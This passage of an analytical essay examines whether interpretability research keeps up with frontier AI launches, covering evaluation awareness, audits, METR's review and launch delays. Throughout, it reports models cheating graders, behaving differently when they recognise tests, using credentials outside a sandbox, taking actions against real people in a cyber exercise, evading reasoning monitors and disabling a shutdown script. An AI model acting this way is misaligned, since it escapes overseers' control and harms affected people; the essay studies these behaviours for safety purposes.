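| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 24% | Training episodes in coding tasks with an easily cheated grader | Hidden awareness of a grader |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Automated behavioural audit | Awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice |

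cheema complains that even the 43% is hard to interpret. A transcript in which the model clearly recognised the test but did nothing differently would score 5 at most, so total awareness could be well above 43%. More importantly, cheema finds little or nothing in the card about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

It isn't obvious whether recognising a test makes a model behave better or worse. One would expect it to behave better, and an outside experiment found this a few days after the launch. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a coding environment built to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% with an added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The results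 cover one environment and a line chosen because it had made a marked difference in earlier work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

OpenAI researchers found the opposite in a study of six models, which Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises. They compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones, yet they respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed its purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warnings as an attack. The test cases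 only approximately matched the real ones.

Knowing how often a model is aware that it is being tested is therefore not enough to correct the test results. Researchers have to change that awareness and measure how the model's behaviour changes, which was the purpose of Anthropic's steering experiments on Opus 4.6.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain the model). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. It was also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The lower rate may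 mean that the model has become safer or that it has become better at recognising this kind of scenario.

The figures for Opus 5.5 support the first explanation. It scored almost the same as Mythos 5.1 for test awareness (36% against 35%), but broke out of its sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios. Awareness, at least as Anthropic measures it, can't account for most of the difference in breakout rates. The awareness scores and breakout rates come from different tests, though, and a model could be unusually good at recognising sandboxes in particular.

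### What other developers have disclosed

OpenAI's figures for test awareness come from what its models write in their reasoning. Infobae describes three ways the company measures alignment: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models during training and use, and AI auditors that use a lot of computing power to search for failures. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. None of the three methods, as described, requires reading activations.

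A model's written reasoning may become less reliable as evidence. The thezvi post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card for its latest models, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI has tools for reading model internals, such as its sparse autoencoder method for tracing misaligned answers, but its published study of that method wasn't an audit of a new model.

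Google DeepMind's two Gemma Scope releases can't be used on Gemini, so they don't give outsiders a way to check a Gemini launch.

### Incidents that the audits didn't prevent

On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported an incident with Mythos 5. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with its cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

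This incident is more troubling because Anthropic already had interpretability evidence, reported in the June system card, suggesting that the model represented its reckless actions as transgressions. An audit can identify a tendency and still not prevent the harm if the developer can't train the tendency away or doesn't restrict the model enough.

Anthropic's alignment team published its investigation on 23 October, 80 days after the institute's report. The team examined one transcript in depth and then the other eight. Anthropic has also announced an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Lindsey says such investigations are now also part of the interpretability team's work.

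These investigations also lag behind releases. When the October assessment appeared, Mythos 5 was four and a half months old and Mythos 5.1 had been out since 1 September. Mythos 5.2 followed 17 days later. Anthropic's staff presumably knew the main results before publication and could have used them on the newer models. Customers who wanted to know why Mythos 5 had misbehaved had to wait until a newer version was available.

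In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The change came after several rounds of audits that included interpretability.

### METR's review of the evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the company's full argument that the risk is low. Part of that argument is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. Four claims support this part, and they concern experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. Interpretability is one of several sources of evidence, and the first claim depends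 on old models being a good guide to new ones. The report also lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

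They criticize the whole argument, not NLAs or SAEs in particular. Still, Anthropic's evidence included audits with those tools, and METR was not persuaded that serious misalignment would have shown up. Reading some of a new model's activations by launch day is an achievement, but it falls well short of understanding the model.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or stop its publication but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback. METR (2026) also had an unredacted copy of the earlier risk report on Opus 4.6, and found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly. That review appeared five weeks after the model's launch.

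METR and the UK AI Security Institute both tested the 5.2 model before release. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR had an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic launched. For outside testers, as for the interpretability team, the model can still change after they examine it.

Most of what the public learns about a model's internals is what its developer decides to release. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing awkward findings, such as models' rising awareness of being tested and their hidden reasoning about graders. But it also chooses the examples, scoring rules and cut-offs, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements without the weights.

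In the 5.2 card, Anthropic presents its case on misalignment as a list of changes since the previous assessment. thezvi thinks this is probably unavoidable at the current pace of releases, but worries that each change will seem too minor to overturn the old conclusion. Anthropic accepts there that the model's greater capabilities weaken the claim that relies on the alignment assessment, but keeps its overall conclusion because it considers the other evidence sufficient.

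## What researchers and laboratory leaders say about keeping pace

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the long run, he hoped for a kind of brain scan that would reveal whether a new model tends to lie, seek power or fall for tricks that bypass its safeguards.

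In the essay, Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035). He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and found it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. If both forecasts were right, reliable tools would arrive at least three years after such AI. Anthropic's 2027 goal therefore meant doing much of the work years before Amodei expected anyone to finish it.

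He was optimistic because the field had moved fast. A year earlier, nobody could trace a language model's reasoning or identify millions of concepts inside it. But he also estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, and Anthropic had found about 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, or about 3% of that number.

Amodei also had interests in the argument, which he stated openly. Anthropic was recruiting interpretability researchers and planned to use interpretability to win customers in industries that have to explain their decisions. Fortune (2026) described a later essay of his as partly a marketing message, because the work that makes Claude safer also makes it more reliable for businesses, but didn't suggest that he was insincere.

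### Where the 2027 goal stands

The goal doesn't appear in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company's public list of safety targets. In an October 2026 update, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It also retired the roadmap's alignment goal, which concerned Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), while it considers which alignment goals work best. Anthropic has not replaced it with another alignment goal that has a target date.

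Anthropic now uses interpretability routinely, but there is little sign that it reliably detects most problems. Nobody knows how many problems a real model has, so the best available check is to plant one and see whether an auditor finds it. In the hidden-motive test, AI auditors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) succeeded in at most 15% of attempts when they couldn't see the training data. METR's reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Unless Anthropic has much better unpublished results, it won't meet the goal by the start of 2027. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, it has thirteen months left.

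AI capabilities are advancing roughly on Amodei's schedule. Anthropic says in its roadmap that it is plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

### Working on the problems current models have

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on complete reverse-engineering during 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that progress had disappointed them. Feature dictionaries still leave large errors that show no sign of going away. When a researcher disables one part of a model, other parts take over some of its work, which makes the result harder to interpret. Most methods also work poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools, which is where the important behaviour now is.

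The team instead picks a safety problem, finds a task that gives measurable feedback on it, and tries the simplest method first. In their main example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team weakened this awareness with a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better, despite the field's extensive work on them.

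A team can make a steering vector for a new model almost immediately, so this approach has hardly any tool lag. It also benefits from new models. Nanda noted in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that a year earlier researchers had no model with this behaviour to study. His team aims to learn within two weeks whether a line of research is promising, which is shorter than the average gap between Anthropic's launches in 2026.

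Sometimes the simplest way to investigate a model's behaviour doesn't involve its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Internal methods required a lot of resources on such a large model, so Nanda and colleagues read its written reasoning instead. The model seemed confused by conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

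Anthropic's team has also turned to work that should pay off within 18 months. One reason Lindsey gave in December 2026 is a warning about methods like the one used on Gemini. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If written reasoning becomes a poor guide, developers will depend more on tools that read activations, and a lag in those tools will matter more.

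Both teams work for companies that launch models, where research that helps with the next launch is easy to justify. The DeepMind team's account is still fairly credible because they criticize their own work in it, writing that they learned little from their first six months on SAEs.

The best objection to this strategy is that it would have ruled out many great discoveries. One commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. Nanda and colleagues concede that this objection might be right. They disagree among themselves about how much open-ended research the field needs, but they think such research already attracts too many people, because researchers enjoy it.

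*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that work on measurable tasks can gradually displace work aimed at understanding models. Interpretability has to compete with methods that need fewer resources and don't examine a model's internals, so projects survive if they beat a benchmark, whether or not they explain anything.

The Sonnet 4.5 example, the most persuasive case for the pragmatic approach, partly supports these critics because it came from a team that follows only part of that approach. According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful while looking for it. His team tends to explore an odd behaviour freely until they work out what is going on.

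### Staying with an older model

Researchers mostly make the case for studying older models by choosing to study them. When Goel and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds answers, the model was 13 months old, but the team already had a dictionary for it and a method for tracing its attention. Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer.

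The team found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to reduce attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This explanation is more complete than a steering vector gives, and it built directly on the team's work on the same model, published four months earlier. A team that moved to every new release would have had to rebuild its tools before investigating this.

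Old findings also have some lasting value if models keep the same basic mechanisms. The evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 plans rhymes, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, suggests that some models do. Even when a mechanism changes, the method used to study it may still be useful. Nanda and colleagues argue that research on a model far from future systems is valuable mainly because it shows which methods work. This is a good argument for research on old models, though they don't present it as one.

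Older models lack the behaviours that safety researchers now worry about most. Studying Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, will not explain how Mythos 5.2 solves hard problems without writing down its reasoning. The DeepMind team also warns that very small models like GPT-2 Small have quirks that may not generalise, and that much of the field's work doesn't transfer well. The warning about quirks applies less to Haiku, which was a commercial product. An older model is a reasonable choice for developing a method or studying a basic mechanism, but someone has to repeat the main experiments on a current model before a developer uses the results in a safety argument.

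### Handing the analysis to AI

Human labour was the slowest part of circuit tracing that a company couldn't speed up by buying chips. If AI agents can do that labour, interpretability research should get faster with each new model, an advantage none of the other proposals has. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic already used AI to describe features and was working on automating the search for circuits.

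Cammarata found far more understandable neurons this time, in GPT-2 XL, with modern AI tools to help him, Hindustan Times reports. His result shows the possible gain from such tools, but he checked only 500 of the model's 307,200 neurons, and frontier models have millions.

Analysis will close the gap only if it speeds up more than model development does. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. If a study takes 150 days and a new model comes out every 25 days, the study appears six models late. If AI halves both times, the study still appears six models late.

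A more serious objection is that the AI doing the analysis may be unreliable or misaligned. Anthropic raised this in documents it filed with the US financial regulator on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company warned that misaligned behaviour during internal use could compromise safety research, and that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment. Anthropic also disclosed that AI systems assigned to assess other models had shown misaligned behaviour.

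Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast. The disclosed incidents are stronger evidence because they have already happened. They are a reason to prefer automated analyses whose results people can check, such as the finding that faulty training data caused Claude Opus 4.6's language switching. An AI agent's assurance that a new model has no hidden goals would be much harder to check.

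### Slowing the launches

Developers could also give interpretability researchers more time. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Before it uses major algorithm changes in training, the company is also assessing whether they would make models harder to monitor. That check could help interpretability more than the delay, because it might prevent some models from becoming harder to study.

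Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. The table compares these periods with how long various kinds of work have taken.

| Work | Time | Shortest wait that covers it |
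|---|---|---|
| Fitting a Jacobian lens to an 8-billion-parameter model | 5 hours on one H100 | 14 days |
| Main training of an NLA for one layer of a 27-billion-parameter model | 1.5 days on 16 H100s | 14 days |
| First check on a new line of research at Google DeepMind | 2 weeks | 14 days |
| Training the 30-million-feature dictionary in the earlier cost example | 5 days to 10 weeks on 1,000 H100s | 14 to 90 days |
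| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 risk report | 5 weeks after launch | 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's published investigation of the UK AISI incident | 80 days | 90 days |
| A typical published study of a Claude model | 3 to 6 months | 90 days at best |

Two weeks is enough to run the quick tools and take a first look at a surprising behaviour, but even 90 days would rarely be enough for a study as thorough as the published ones.

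The timing of the wait matters as much as its length. Anthropic's six-week delay comes before pretraining, when the new model has no activations to study. Researchers can use the time to improve their methods or catch up on current models. The company can also keep launching products built on its existing base models. The 14-day wait is better timed because safety researchers can work on the new model itself. But it restricts how Anthropic uses the model for research, and doesn't require anyone to finish an audit before customers get access.

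Launches would have to slow much more for long studies to keep up. Opus models have come out every 2.3 months on average, so a five-month study begun on launch day would still cover the current Opus when it ended only if Anthropic released new ones less than half as often. To finish the study before launch, the company would have to hold each completed model for five months. It has come close to that once, with Mythos. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up a large part of its lead as a result.

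The main objection to slowing down alone is that competitors would gain ground. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In 2025 he hoped that export controls would give the United States a lead of one or two years, part of which it could "spend" on interpretability. He still considers a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

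thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei allows. thezvi also complains that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but doesn't explain why he believes that it can, or how he would find out that it couldn't.

Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify the delay, since only Anthropic knew the original date and only it will decide when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in its October filing about a delay of more than a month. The blog accepts that there was probably some delay, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

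Anthropic also had a financial interest in how people received the announcement. It had gone public eleven days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may not explain much of the rise. Still, investors didn't seem to regard six weeks as a serious loss.

### Doubts about interpretability at any speed

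Some researchers doubt that more time would be enough. In a 2025 interview that Robert Wiblin summarised, Nanda said the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that models are complex and messy in so many ways that he saw no realistic prospect of understanding enough of them to give robust guarantees. He still values partial understanding, but objects to relying on interpretability as proof that a model is safe.

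Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and helped create the field, has also warned that much of what happens in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. His warning carries some weight because he has good reason to hope it's wrong.

Cammarata is the most prominent optimist. Hyperdimensional quotes his view that interpretability may be far more tractable than people assumed, possibly in the near term. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi reports that some OpenAI staff treated Cammarata's essay as a historic breakthrough, while several interpretability researchers called it only fine. thezvi doesn't think the work shows that interpretability will soon be solved. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has been in talks to acquire or work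 with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer. There is no evidence that the talks influenced anyone's praise, but the more reserved specialists are probably the better guide.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this argument depends on how much of what researchers learn about one model applies to the next. If most mechanisms persist, a long study of an old model is worthwhile and the lag does little harm. Tests so far suggest that general findings carry over better than details, but hardly any have tracked one mechanism through several successive frontier models.

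People also disagree about how thoroughly researchers must understand a model to ensure it is safe. The steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 exposed a misleading test result although nobody fully understood how the model recognised tests. If developers mainly need to catch known kinds of problems, tools that are ready by launch day may be enough. Ruling out problems that nobody has thought of is much harder, and Nanda doubts that interpretability can ever do it. Amodei's goal of detecting "most" problems falls between the two, so he and Nanda may disagree more about timing than about what is possible.

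The speed of automation is the hardest of these questions to judge from outside. METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed applies to well-specified tasks, such as writing code that has to pass a test. In interpretability, training a dictionary is well specified, but deciding what a group of features means, or whether an explanation is complete, is not. Claude Opus 4.7 did poorly when researchers tested it on a small part of this less-specified work. AI may therefore speed up building models and interpretability tools well before it speeds up understanding what the tools show.
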